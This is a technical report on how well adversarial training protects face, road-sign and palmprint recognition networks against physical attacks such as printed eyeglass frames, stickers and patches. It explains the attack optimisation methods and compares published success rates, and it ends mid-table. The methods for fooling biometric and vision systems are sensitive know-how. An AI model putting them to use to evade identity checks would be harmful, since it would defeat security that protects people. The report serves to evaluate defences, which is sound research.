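# How vulnerable recognition models remain to physical attacks after adversarial training

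## Recognition models, physical attacks and adversarial training

A recognition model is a neural network that takes a recording, such as a photograph of a face or a few seconds of speech, and returns an identity or a category. Phones use these models to unlock, border posts use them to check travellers, and cars use them to read road signs. A physical attack is an object or sound that causes the model to make an error when a camera or microphone records it. Researchers have built such attacks from eyeglass frames, stickers, face masks, clothing and played sound. Adversarial training, the most popular defence, trains the network on inputs that an algorithm alters at each training step to increase the network's error. How well this protects against a physical object depends considerably on the object tested.

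NIST (2025), the US standards agency, records that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The attackers wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of other people. These methods are cruder than the computed patterns described below, so the figure is evidence that people want to fool these systems, but it doesn't measure how common computed attacks are.

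### Identification and verification

A face recognition system consists of a camera, a pre-processing stage that aligns and normalises the face, and a network that turns the aligned image into numbers (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*). How the system uses these numbers depends on its task.

In closed-set identification, the network chooses from a fixed list of people, all of whom appeared in its training data. Its last layer assigns a probability to every name on the list, and the system reports the most probable one. The system will therefore give a stranger a wrong name, unless the operator sets a minimum probability below which it reports nobody.

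Open-set verification means deciding whether two recordings show the same person, who usually did not appear in the training data. The network turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should lie close to the vectors of other images of the same person and far from everybody else's. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 numbers per face and compared faces by the squared distance between their vectors. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used 512 numbers and compared the angles between vectors. It also explains that a good closed-set classifier is not automatically a good verifier, because ordinary classification training separates the people on the list but does not pull each person's images together tightly enough to tell strangers apart. Its method therefore requires an extra angular margin between identities during training.

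A verification system needs a threshold. If $D$ is the distance between two feature vectors, the system accepts the pair as the same person when $D$ is at most $d$. Two rates describe any choice of $d$:

$$\text{TAR}(d)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs with } D\le d}{\text{all genuine pairs}},\qquad \text{FAR}(d)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs with } D\le d}{\text{all impostor pairs}}$$

TAR is the true accept rate (Schroff and colleagues call it the validation rate) and FAR is the false accept rate. Raising $d$ raises both. Operators usually choose an acceptable FAR, such as one impostor pair in a thousand, and then measure the TAR at that setting. The actual FAR can drift from the chosen value when the data change. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) reports that thresholds set for a FAR of 0.01 on validation data produced a significantly higher FAR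 on neutral face images.

An attacker may attempt dodging, where the system fails to recognise them, or impersonation, where it takes them for a particular other person. In closed-set identification, dodging succeeds if any wrong name ranks first, while impersonation needs one specific name to rank first, which is generally harder. In verification, a dodger has to push their feature vector beyond the threshold distance from that of their enrolled photograph, while an impersonator has to bring theirs within that distance of the victim's. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

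### How an attack is computed

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the answers are wrong. An attack turns this round: it holds the weights still and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the usual form as

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

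where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds. The constraint keeps the change small. The most common version is the ℓ∞ bound, under which no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and $\epsilon=8$ is a typical choice. This formula describes dodging. An impersonator instead lowers the loss for the victim's label.

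To solve the problem efficiently, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and computing it requires the network's weights. Researchers call this the white-box setting and study it mainly because, according to NIST, it tests a system against the worst case. An attacker without the weights can optimise the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. The demanding test for a defended model is an adaptive attack, which is optimised against that model itself.

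Someone standing in front of a camera cannot shift every pixel by a few levels. They can only change what they wear or hold. Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, express this with a mask:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(S(x+M\odot\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\in\Delta$$

Here $S$ is the recognition system, $\ell$ is the attacker's objective, and $M$ is a grid the size of the image, with ones on the object and zeros elsewhere. The operator $\odot$ multiplies $M$ and $\delta$ entry by entry, which removes any change outside the object. The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes, which for printed objects often include almost any colour.

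In a face image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker with $\epsilon=8$ can change all 50,176 pixels, each by about 3% of the intensity scale. An attacker using eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of the image can change only about 3,260 pixels, but can take any of them from black to white. Neither attack satisfies the other's constraints, because changing a frame pixel by 200 levels breaks the ℓ∞ bound and a faint change to the cheek falls outside the frame mask. Training a network against faint changes across the whole image therefore doesn't expose it to large changes confined to one area.

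### The printed eyeglass frames

Much of the later work builds on *Accessorize to a Crime*, in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked two closed-set networks derived from a strong academic face model. One network could recognize 10 people and the other 143, and both groups included the three researchers who would wear the eyeglass frames used in the attack. The networks correctly identified about 97% of ordinary test images.

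The team first altered the whole face digitally. Every attempt succeeded, changing pixels by only 1.7 levels on average. But printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, about thirteen times the size of those changes. So they confined the attack to eyeglass frames, where changes could be large. They optimised one pattern over many photographs of the same wearer, shifted and tilted the frames slightly during the optimisation, and favoured smooth patterns in colours a printer can reproduce.

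Each wearer then put on the printed frames and posed for 30 to 50 photographs per session. The table gives the share of photographs on which the attack worked. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network also assigned the victim a probability above 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
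|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging nearly always worked. Impersonation depended on the pairing of wearer and victim. Wearer A, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in most of his photographs, while wearer B rarely passed as Colin Powell. The threshold, an ordinary setting unrelated to adversarial defence, cut A's success rate against the smaller network almost in half and reduced the success rates of the two weakest impersonations to zero.

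When wearer C tried to dodge recognition by the smaller network, the standard frames failed on all of his photographs. He reached an 80% success rate only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspected that this was because only C had worn glasses in the training photographs, so glasses of any kind counted as evidence for C. If they were right, the training photographs had accidentally given the network some protection against this one accessory when C wore it.

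The experiment took place in a room without outside windows, with the wearers at a fixed distance and keeping neutral expressions. It shows that the attack is possible, but with only three wearers and these controlled conditions, it cannot establish a success rate for people in general, let alone for street cameras.

### Surviving the camera

Printing distorts the colours of an adversarial pattern on eyeglass frames. Turning the head changes the shape of the frames in the image, lighting changes their brightness, and the camera adds noise. A pattern optimised for one exact image tends to stop working under any of these changes.

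The usual answer is to optimise over random transformations, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* under the name Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). The attacker writes down a distribution $T$ of things that may happen between object and network, such as rotation, a change of distance, lighting or noise, and looks for an altered input $x'$ that works on average over all of them:

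$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong class the attacker has chosen. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At every step, the algorithm draws fresh transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average. An attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change to the original.

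Athalye and colleagues attacked an ordinary object classifier. Across 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong class for 83.4% of views on average. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle, the chosen class, in 82 photographs, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso, the chosen class, in 59, as something else wrong in 31 and as a baseball in 10. The turtle attack therefore succeeded 82% of the time as an impersonation, which requires the chosen class, and 98% of the time as a dodge, which allows any wrong class. Papers differ in which they count.

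EOT has since become the standard pipeline for physical attacks, according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026). It has also spread beyond faces and objects. *CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an EOT-type objective to design a patch that disrupts palmprint recognition, which is now used for payments and access control.

Experiments on such attacks differ in how much of the attack they carry out physically. A digital attack directly changes the pixels or audio samples in a file, usually by a small amount everywhere. A simulated physical attack is also done on a computer, but it adds something to the image that a person could make, such as eyeglasses pasted onto a photograph. Many papers call these attacks "physically realizable", which is easy to misread as meaning that they were carried out physically. Wu and colleagues state that they only simulate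 stickers and frames on digital images and do not consider printability or changes of viewpoint. In a physical trial, somebody makes the object or plays the sound, and a real camera or microphone records it.

Simulation is popular because a researcher can attack thousands of images overnight, whereas physical trials need participants and take more time. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) used 10 participants. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe their trial, with 20 participants and 1,120 photographs, as one of the most extensive of its kind.

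Tong and colleagues argue that a model's robustness in simulation is a lower bound on its robustness in reality, because a simulated attacker faces fewer constraints than one who has to print and wear the object. A trial of painted face patterns by Borsukiewicz and colleagues is consistent with this. Their simulation overestimated how well the patterns worked on real faces, though it generally ranked patterns and models in the right order. But the argument compares the best simulated attack with the best physical one, so a simulated test gives no such bound if it uses a weak search or an object that no determined attacker would pick.

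### One step of adversarial training

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

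The inner maximum is the attack from the earlier formula, with $\mathcal{S}$ as the set of changes the attacker may make and $\mathcal{D}$ as the source of labelled examples. The outer minimum is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

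The gradient $\nabla_x L$ indicates whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it.

The team used $\epsilon=8$, $\alpha=2$ and seven repetitions for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

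1. The algorithm takes a batch of labelled images and moves every pixel value by a random amount of at most 8.
2. With the weights fixed, it computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, moves each value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and projects. Take a value that was originally 120. It may range from 112 to 128. If the random start put it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection turns into 128.
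3. After seven such moves, the algorithm computes the loss on the altered images with their correct labels and updates the weights to lower that loss.

The network has changed slightly by the next batch, so that batch's altered images are different too. The method depends on regenerating the images for each batch, but this slows training because every weight update needs seven extra gradient computations.

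A wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack with the same bound. The method has been refined for years since these early results, but NIST still lists lower accuracy on clean inputs among its usual drawbacks.

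### What the training does not guarantee

If the inner maximum of the min-max objective is small for a given image, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the network on that image. But PGD only finds a point with high loss, and others may have higher loss. Mądry and colleagues looked for such points by restarting the attack 100,000 times on individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient-based attackers will not do much better. The researchers acknowledged that isolated worse cases could still exist. In their results, a longer search lowered the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD to 45.8% against 20.

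Adversarial training can fail completely if the attack used in training is too weak. In one experiment, a network trained with a one-step attack at large $\epsilon$ adapted to the narrow set of altered images this attack produces and showed no robustness against PGD.

The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ matters more for physical attacks. Even a perfect solution of the inner problem would cover only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and eyeglass frames with arbitrary colours are not in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, state that defences of this type are safe against specific attacks but still vulnerable to attacks that work by other mechanisms. A network may still resist an attack outside $\mathcal{S}$ because some of what it learned carries over, but the formula gives no reason to count on this, and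 only an experiment can show whether it happens.

### Residual vulnerability

Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training partly reduced the success of their palmprint patch but that "substantial residual vulnerability remains". In this report, residual vulnerability means the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after adversarial training, for a stated attack and attacker. ASR is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal.

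Suppose an eyeglass attack fools an ordinary network on 180 of 200 photographs, an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. The owner retrains the network adversarially, the attacker designs new frames against the retrained network, and these succeed on 54 of the 200 photographs. The residual vulnerability is 27%, an absolute reduction of 63 percentage points and a relative reduction of 63/90, or 70%. If another attack's ASR dropped from 30% to 9%, the relative reduction would also be 70%, but the residual vulnerability would be a third as large. A paper that reports only the relative reduction does not distinguish between the two cases.

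In verification, accept rates should be reported alongside the ASR, because a system that rejects everyone has an impersonation rate of zero but is useless. The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. If each try succeeds 27% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker with five tries has a 79% chance of getting through at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because tries are rarely independent: the same person in the same frames tends to fail in the same way. Sharif and colleagues similarly noted that their weakest impersonations, which succeeded one time in six, may be enough against an access-control system that does not limit attempts.

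## Models trained on small digital changes, tested with eyeglass frames and stickers

Training against small digital changes had already helped malware detectors resist some realistic evasion attacks. Wu and colleagues were the first to test whether it does the same for image recognition models, using simulated eyeglass frames on faces and simulated stickers on stop signs.

### The test bed

The face network is a closed-set classifier that identifies which of ten people a photograph shows. The photographs come from VGGFace, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The team kept the convolutional layers of an existing VGGFace network, replaced its final layers with smaller ones that output ten names, and trained the result on 3,178 photographs. It classified 98.94% of 470 test photographs correctly.

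The attacker has the network's weights and tries to avoid being recognised. The eyeglass frames have the same shape as those used by Sharif and colleagues and cover 6.5% of the pixels. The attack starts from the best of five colours and improves the pattern for up to 300 gradient steps. It does this separately for each defended network, which makes it an adaptive attack.

The traffic-sign network is much smaller, with three convolutional layers and input images of 32 by 32 pixels. It classifies 16 types of US road sign and got 98.69% of 1,148 validation images right, including all 40 stop signs that the team then attacked. The stickers are a group of small rectangles on the sign. An attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer.

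Wu and colleagues trained both networks adversarially with PGD under an ℓ∞ bound. Ordinary adversarial training worked on faces at $\epsilon=4$ and $\epsilon=8$ but made no progress at $\epsilon=16$. To reach larger bounds, they used curriculum adversarial training, which first trains at $\epsilon=4$, continues from the resulting network at $\epsilon=8$, and keeps doubling $\epsilon$ up to 32.

### Results against frames and stickers

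No version of the face network resisted the eyeglass-frame attack well once it ran for more than about 20 steps. The best version, produced by ordinary adversarial training at $\epsilon=8$, still fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks. Training with 50 PGD steps instead of 7 made almost no difference.

That network correctly identified fewer than 70% of unaltered photographs, at least 29 points below the undefended network (the paper's text puts the drop at about 20). Its residual vulnerability is therefore above 60% if every wrong answer under attack counts, but it got more than 30% of the photographs wrong even without the frames. Curriculum training kept accuracy on unaltered photographs much higher (90.64% at $\epsilon=16$, for example), but the resulting networks were far less robust to the frames, even at $\epsilon=32$.

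On stop signs the best network came from curriculum training at $\epsilon=16$.

| Sticker attack steps | Undefended network | Curriculum training, $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 42.5% |

Training lowered the success rate of the longest attack from 75% to 57.5%, a difference of only seven signs in a test of 40. Most of the other variants did at best marginally better than the undefended network, and those trained at $\epsilon=32$ misread more than 90% of unaltered stop signs.

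The team also tried randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. It was nearly useless against the frames, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. Against the stickers it did better than adversarial training, with 62.5% accuracy after 1,000 steps. How much protection carries over from small digital changes to physical objects evidently depends on the object and the network, and would be hard to predict.

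### The same training against the attack it was built for

To check whether failed adversarial training could explain these results, Wu and colleagues attacked the curriculum-trained networks with 20 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ bound, the kind of attack the networks had been trained on. The table gives accuracy on the 470 faces and on the validation images of all 16 sign types.

| Training | Faces, no attack | Faces, $\epsilon=8$ | Faces, $\epsilon=16$ | Signs, no attack | Signs, $\epsilon=8$ | Signs, $\epsilon=16$ |
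|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.94% | 0% | 0% | 98.69% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| Curriculum, $\epsilon=4$ | 97.45% | 46.60% | 5.11% | 99.13% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| Curriculum, $\epsilon=8$ | 96.17% | 69.36% | 9.57% | 98.72% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| Curriculum, $\epsilon=16$ | 90.64% | 73.62% | 35.96% | 96.95% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| Curriculum, $\epsilon=32$ | 80.85% | 63.82% | 43.62% | 65.63% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

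At $\epsilon=8$ the digital attack fooled the undefended face network on every photograph, while the network trained up to $\epsilon=16$ still identified 73.62%. The training worked against digital attacks but not against eyeglass frames.

### How different the two attacks are

One can put rough numbers on the mismatch. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so $n=150{,}528$ values in all. The ℓ2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. If an attacker moves every value by the full $\epsilon=8$, the ℓ2 size is

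$$\epsilon\sqrt{n}=8\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 3{,}100$$

Eyeglass frames cover a share $\rho=0.065$ of the image, or about 9,784 values. If each of these can move across the whole range from 0 to 255, the largest possible size is

$$255\sqrt{\rho n}=255\sqrt{9{,}784}\approx 25{,}000$$

That is about eight times as large, but no real photograph allows a change that big, because a value can only move by 255 if it starts at one end of the range. From mid-grey, each value can move by about 127, which gives a maximum of around 12,600, still four times the digital attacker's.

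The two attackers make almost the same total change if we instead add up the absolute changes (the ℓ1 size). The digital attacker's total is $8\times150{,}528$, about 1.20 million levels. The total for the frame attacker who starts from mid-grey is $127.5\times9{,}784$, about 1.25 million, concentrated in a fifteenth of the image.

Training with a larger $\epsilon$ is not a practical fix, because an ℓ∞ attacker would need $\epsilon\approx65$ to match the eyeglass frames' maximum ℓ2 size, and ordinary training already failed at $\epsilon=16$.

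The size of a change doesn't determine how much it affects a network's answer. Random noise, for example, can have a large ℓ2 size without changing the answer.

### Two explanations

Wu and colleagues think the more likely reason for the poor results is that training works, but the ℓp-bounded attacks it uses (those limited by a norm such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞) are too unlike physical ones. The other explanation they consider is that ℓp-bounded attacks are too hard to train against, so the network never becomes robust in any useful sense. They base their view on the contrast between the digital results and the frame and sticker results.

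The contrast is good evidence against a simple version of the first explanation, since a face network that goes from 0% to 73.62% has learned something. But the face results under digital attack cover only the curriculum-trained networks, so they leave out the $\epsilon=8$ network, which did best against frames. The digital attack also ran for 20 steps, while the frame attack ran for up to 300, though this probably matters little because the frame attack was already succeeding after about 20 steps.

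A reverse test also supports the mismatch explanation. Face networks trained on images carrying an adversarial rectangle had 0% accuracy against the digital attack at $\epsilon=8$, the same as the undefended network. The sign results fit the explanation less well, because rectangle training raised accuracy at $\epsilon=8$ from 24.65% to as much as 46.86%.

The difficulty of training against large perturbations may also explain part of the failure. Ordinary training failed outright at $\epsilon=16$, and at $\epsilon=8$ it reduced the face network's clean accuracy by nearly a third. If large bounds were easy to train against, some of the gap to physical attacks might close. The mismatch between the training perturbations and physical attacks seems to explain most of the failure, but the difficulty of training prevents anyone from compensating with a larger $\epsilon$.

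In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) gave attackers a fixed total amount of change and capped how far any single value could move. On ordinarily trained networks, attackers limited to 32 levels or fewer per value kept at least 95% of their success in all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset by spreading the change more widely.

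Against networks trained under an ℓ∞ bound, however, the APGD attack needed changes larger than 64 levels to keep 95% of its success on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories. This is what one would expect if the training had protected the networks against small changes but left them vulnerable to large, concentrated ones. The SLIDE attack fits this explanation less well, because it kept its success under a cap of 64 levels on CIFAR-10 and of only 4 levels on ImageNet. The researchers had to alter part of SLIDE's algorithm to impose the cap, which makes the results harder to interpret, but the results still show that the pattern is not general.

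### When the training made things worse

Wu and colleagues also tested the face networks against an adversarial patch, a square that an attacker designs once and places on many different images. They computed each patch from 27 photographs to make the network classify faces as one chosen person, then measured how often it still identified the other nine people correctly.

With a patch covering 5% of the image, the undefended network was 80.69% accurate. All eight adversarially trained networks did worse, with accuracies between 21.80% and 57.38%. Their lower accuracy on images without a patch can't explain the whole gap. The network from curriculum training at $\epsilon=4$ identified 97.89% of faces without a patch, almost as many as the undefended network, but only 52.49% with one.

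The order reverses as the patch grows. When the patch covered 20% of the image, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 9.76%. Every adversarially trained network did better, though the best reached only 28.85%. On traffic signs, most of the trained networks already beat the undefended one at 5%. It is unclear why adversarial training hurt accuracy on faces with small patches, and the result may be specific to this test, which used one network design and ten people. Still, an operator would have been wrong to assume that training such a face recognition network on ℓ∞ changes could only help against stickers.

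### Digital robustness in 2026

These are old networks, and adversarial training has improved a great deal since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a demanding set of four attacks.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at $\epsilon=8$. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network classified 45.8% correctly under a weaker attack. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard uses a bound of $\epsilon=4$, the best model classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under attack.

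Digital attacks now fail on most images, but a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images are still misclassified under changes that a person would barely notice. Adversarial training also still lowers accuracy on clean images. The top robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier, and the top robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points behind. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. The robust ImageNet models average 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

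The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible. The leaderboard categories in the review also cover only object classification, not face or voice recognition.

### Do the better models resist patches?

Training on small digital changes mostly does not protect a model against large changes to a small part of an image, as far as anyone has tested. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) tested four publicly available networks adversarially trained at $\epsilon=8$, one of them with extra images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker could choose 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 2% of it, and give them any colour. The networks classified 84.6% to 92.4% of clean images correctly, but only 5.3% to 6.7% under the full set of attacks. An ordinarily trained network scored 0% under the same attacks.

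*SparseFool* (2018) had already reported that ℓ∞ training did little against changes to a few pixels, and the finding still holds after several years of progress on the digital benchmark.

This appears to conflict with the results of Shirian and colleagues, whose APGD attack succeeded on only 28.5% of CIFAR-10 images against an ℓ∞-trained network, compared with about 96% against ordinary ones. The difference is probably due to the size of the attack. Theirs could change the whole image by a total of about 1,020 levels, whereas 20 freely coloured pixels allow up to 15,300. ℓ∞ training seems to give real protection against concentrated changes that are small in total, but very little against large ones. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two teams used different networks.

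Scattered pixels also give an attacker more freedom than a sticker does, because a sticker has to stay in one piece. Zhong and Liu also tested compact patches, but not on the ℓ∞-trained networks. Their patch results show that protection can be specific to the kind of attack used in training. A network that they trained on scattered pixels kept 61.7% accuracy against scattered pixels but 26.7% against a single patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which covers almost the same area. A network trained on patches kept 55.9% accuracy against them.

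Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, compare a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. They took ready-made patches, each designed to make a network report a certain object, and placed them over the main object in the picture. The table gives, for each network, the share of images classified correctly without the patch on which the patch caused any error.

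| Patch | Share of image | Standard network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 5% | 46% | 39% |
| Electric guitar | 5% | 36% | 30% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 5% | 37% | 26% |
| Plate | 1.25% | 21% | 14% |
| Electric guitar | 1.25% | 22% | 12% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 1.25% | 20% | 12% |

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate in every row, by 6 to 11 percentage points. The relative reduction was larger for small patches (between a third and almost half) than for the larger ones (15% to 30%).

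These residual rates almost certainly underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The patches come from an earlier project, *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), which optimised them on three other networks, so this is a transfer attack. Placement also matters. Kimhi and colleagues tried the large plate patch at every position on a fine grid, but only on the standard network. For 84% of images, at least one position fooled it. However, the trained ResNet-50 used a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training and is well short of the current leaders, so a stronger model might do better.

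Pintor and colleagues ran the same patches on 127 networks. The adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as the standard ones, but they almost never gave the answer that the patch was designed to produce. In face recognition terms, the patches still worked for dodging but not for impersonation. This may not hold for patches optimised against the adversarially trained network itself, since targeted patches usually transfer between networks less well than untargeted ones.

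All of these tests use object categories, as does the latest attack of this type, presented in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026). The attack covers about 2% of an image with plain coloured strokes and, without access to the weights, fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 98.4% of ImageNet images. Some research on patches still uses face networks. *IAP* (2025), for example, tests a barely visible patch against older patch attacks on VGGFace identities, but it compares attacks, and the open question concerns training.

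No published test seems to have used frames or patches to attack a face identification network trained with current ℓ∞ methods. The closest recent result on identity is the palmprint patch of Liu and colleagues, which adversarial training only partly stopped. The frame results from 2019 therefore remain the main direct evidence on faces. A modern face network might well do better than 40%, given how much digital robustness has improved, but the few-pixel results on CIFAR-10 are a reason not to assume so.

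## Models trained on simulated stickers

Because of the failure against eyeglass frames, Wu and colleagues changed the attack used in training. Frames and stickers differ in shape, but both cover a small part of the image with colours that the attacker chooses freely. They trained the same face and sign networks on images with a simulated rectangular sticker. They call the attack a rectangular occlusion attack and the training Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). The DOA results are some of the best evidence that adversarial training can work against attacks of this kind, at least in simulation.

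### The rectangular occlusion attack

The attacker may place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any colours. Let $M_r$ be the mask for a rectangle at position $r$, and let $\delta$ hold the new pixel values. The attack then looks for

$$\max_{r}\;\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f((1-M_r)\odot x+M_r\odot\delta;\,\theta),\,y\big)$$

The obvious method is to run PGD at every position and keep the worst result, but this is far too slow. A square of 70 by 70 pixels that moves across a 224 by 224 image in steps of 5 pixels has 961 possible positions. With 50 PGD steps at each, one training image would need about 48,000 gradient computations. Wu and colleagues instead choose the position before they design the pattern:

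1. The algorithm places a plain mid-grey rectangle at each position in turn, in steps of 5 pixels on faces and 2 on signs, and records the loss.
2. It keeps the position where the loss was highest.
3. It runs PGD inside the rectangle at that position and leaves the rest of the image alone. Pixel values may move up to 127.5 levels either side of mid-grey, which allows any colour.

Even the grey search needs hundreds of passes through the network per image, so the team also tried a shortcut that computes the gradient of the loss once, on the unaltered image, and adds up the squared gradient values inside each candidate rectangle. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest sums (10 for signs). *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) timed both versions on 470 face photographs. The exhaustive search took 249 seconds and the gradient shortcut 129, including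 the PGD steps.

Li and Ji also point out that the best place for a grey rectangle, which shows how much the network relies on a region, may not be the best place for a finished adversarial pattern. The training attack is therefore somewhat weaker than the attack in the formula.

DOA replaces the ℓ∞ attack in the min-max objective with this attack and otherwise trains the same way, with new rectangles for every batch. The attack pushes the network towards any wrong answer, so the defender doesn't have to guess whom an attacker wants to impersonate. On faces, Wu and colleagues used rectangles of 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the image, with 30 or 50 PGD steps. They trained for only 5 passes through the photographs, compared with 30 for the networks trained on small digital changes.

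### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

Li and Ji repeated the eyeglass test on the same ten people, using 70 by 70 squares for DOA. The table gives the share of photographs each network still identified correctly after a given number of attack steps.

| Training | No frames | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Small digital changes, $\epsilon=16$ | 97.3% | 37.7% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
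| DOA, gradient shortcut | 99.2% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 99.0% | 89.8% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

With exhaustive search, the residual vulnerability is 14.1%, compared with 63.4% after training on small digital changes and 100% without a defence. DOA also causes no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy under attack was still falling slowly between 200 and 300 attack steps, so a longer attack might cause a few more failures. Tong and colleagues also report an 80% improvement against the frames with DOA, but they found that it fails against face masks.

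On stop signs, the best DOA network was trained with 7 by 7 pixel squares, each covering about 5% of the image, placed by exhaustive search. After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, it misread 9.5% of the signs, and the best version trained with the gradient shortcut misread 16%. The undefended network misread 75%, and the best network trained on small digital changes misread 57.5%.

These are the best of 16 variants, which differ in the rectangle's shape, the search method and the number of PGD steps. Across all 16, accuracy after 1,000 attack steps ranged from 71% to 90.5%, and more PGD steps in training did not reliably improve it. Wu and colleagues compared the variants on the same 40 stop signs they used for the headline result, so 90.5% is probably slightly too high. But even the worst variant, with a residual rate of 29%, did much better than training on small digital changes.

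DOA training reduced accuracy on unaltered images more for the sign network than for the face network. Both DOA versions classified every unaltered stop sign correctly, but across all 16 sign types the accuracy of the exhaustive version fell from 98.69% to 92.51%, which means nearly six times as many errors. The version with the gradient shortcut kept 95.82%. Since a car meets far more ordinary signs than adversarial ones, the less robust network might well be the better choice.

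### Patches larger than the training rectangle

Wu and colleagues also ran their adversarial patch test on the DOA face networks. The table gives accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers.

| Training | No patch | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
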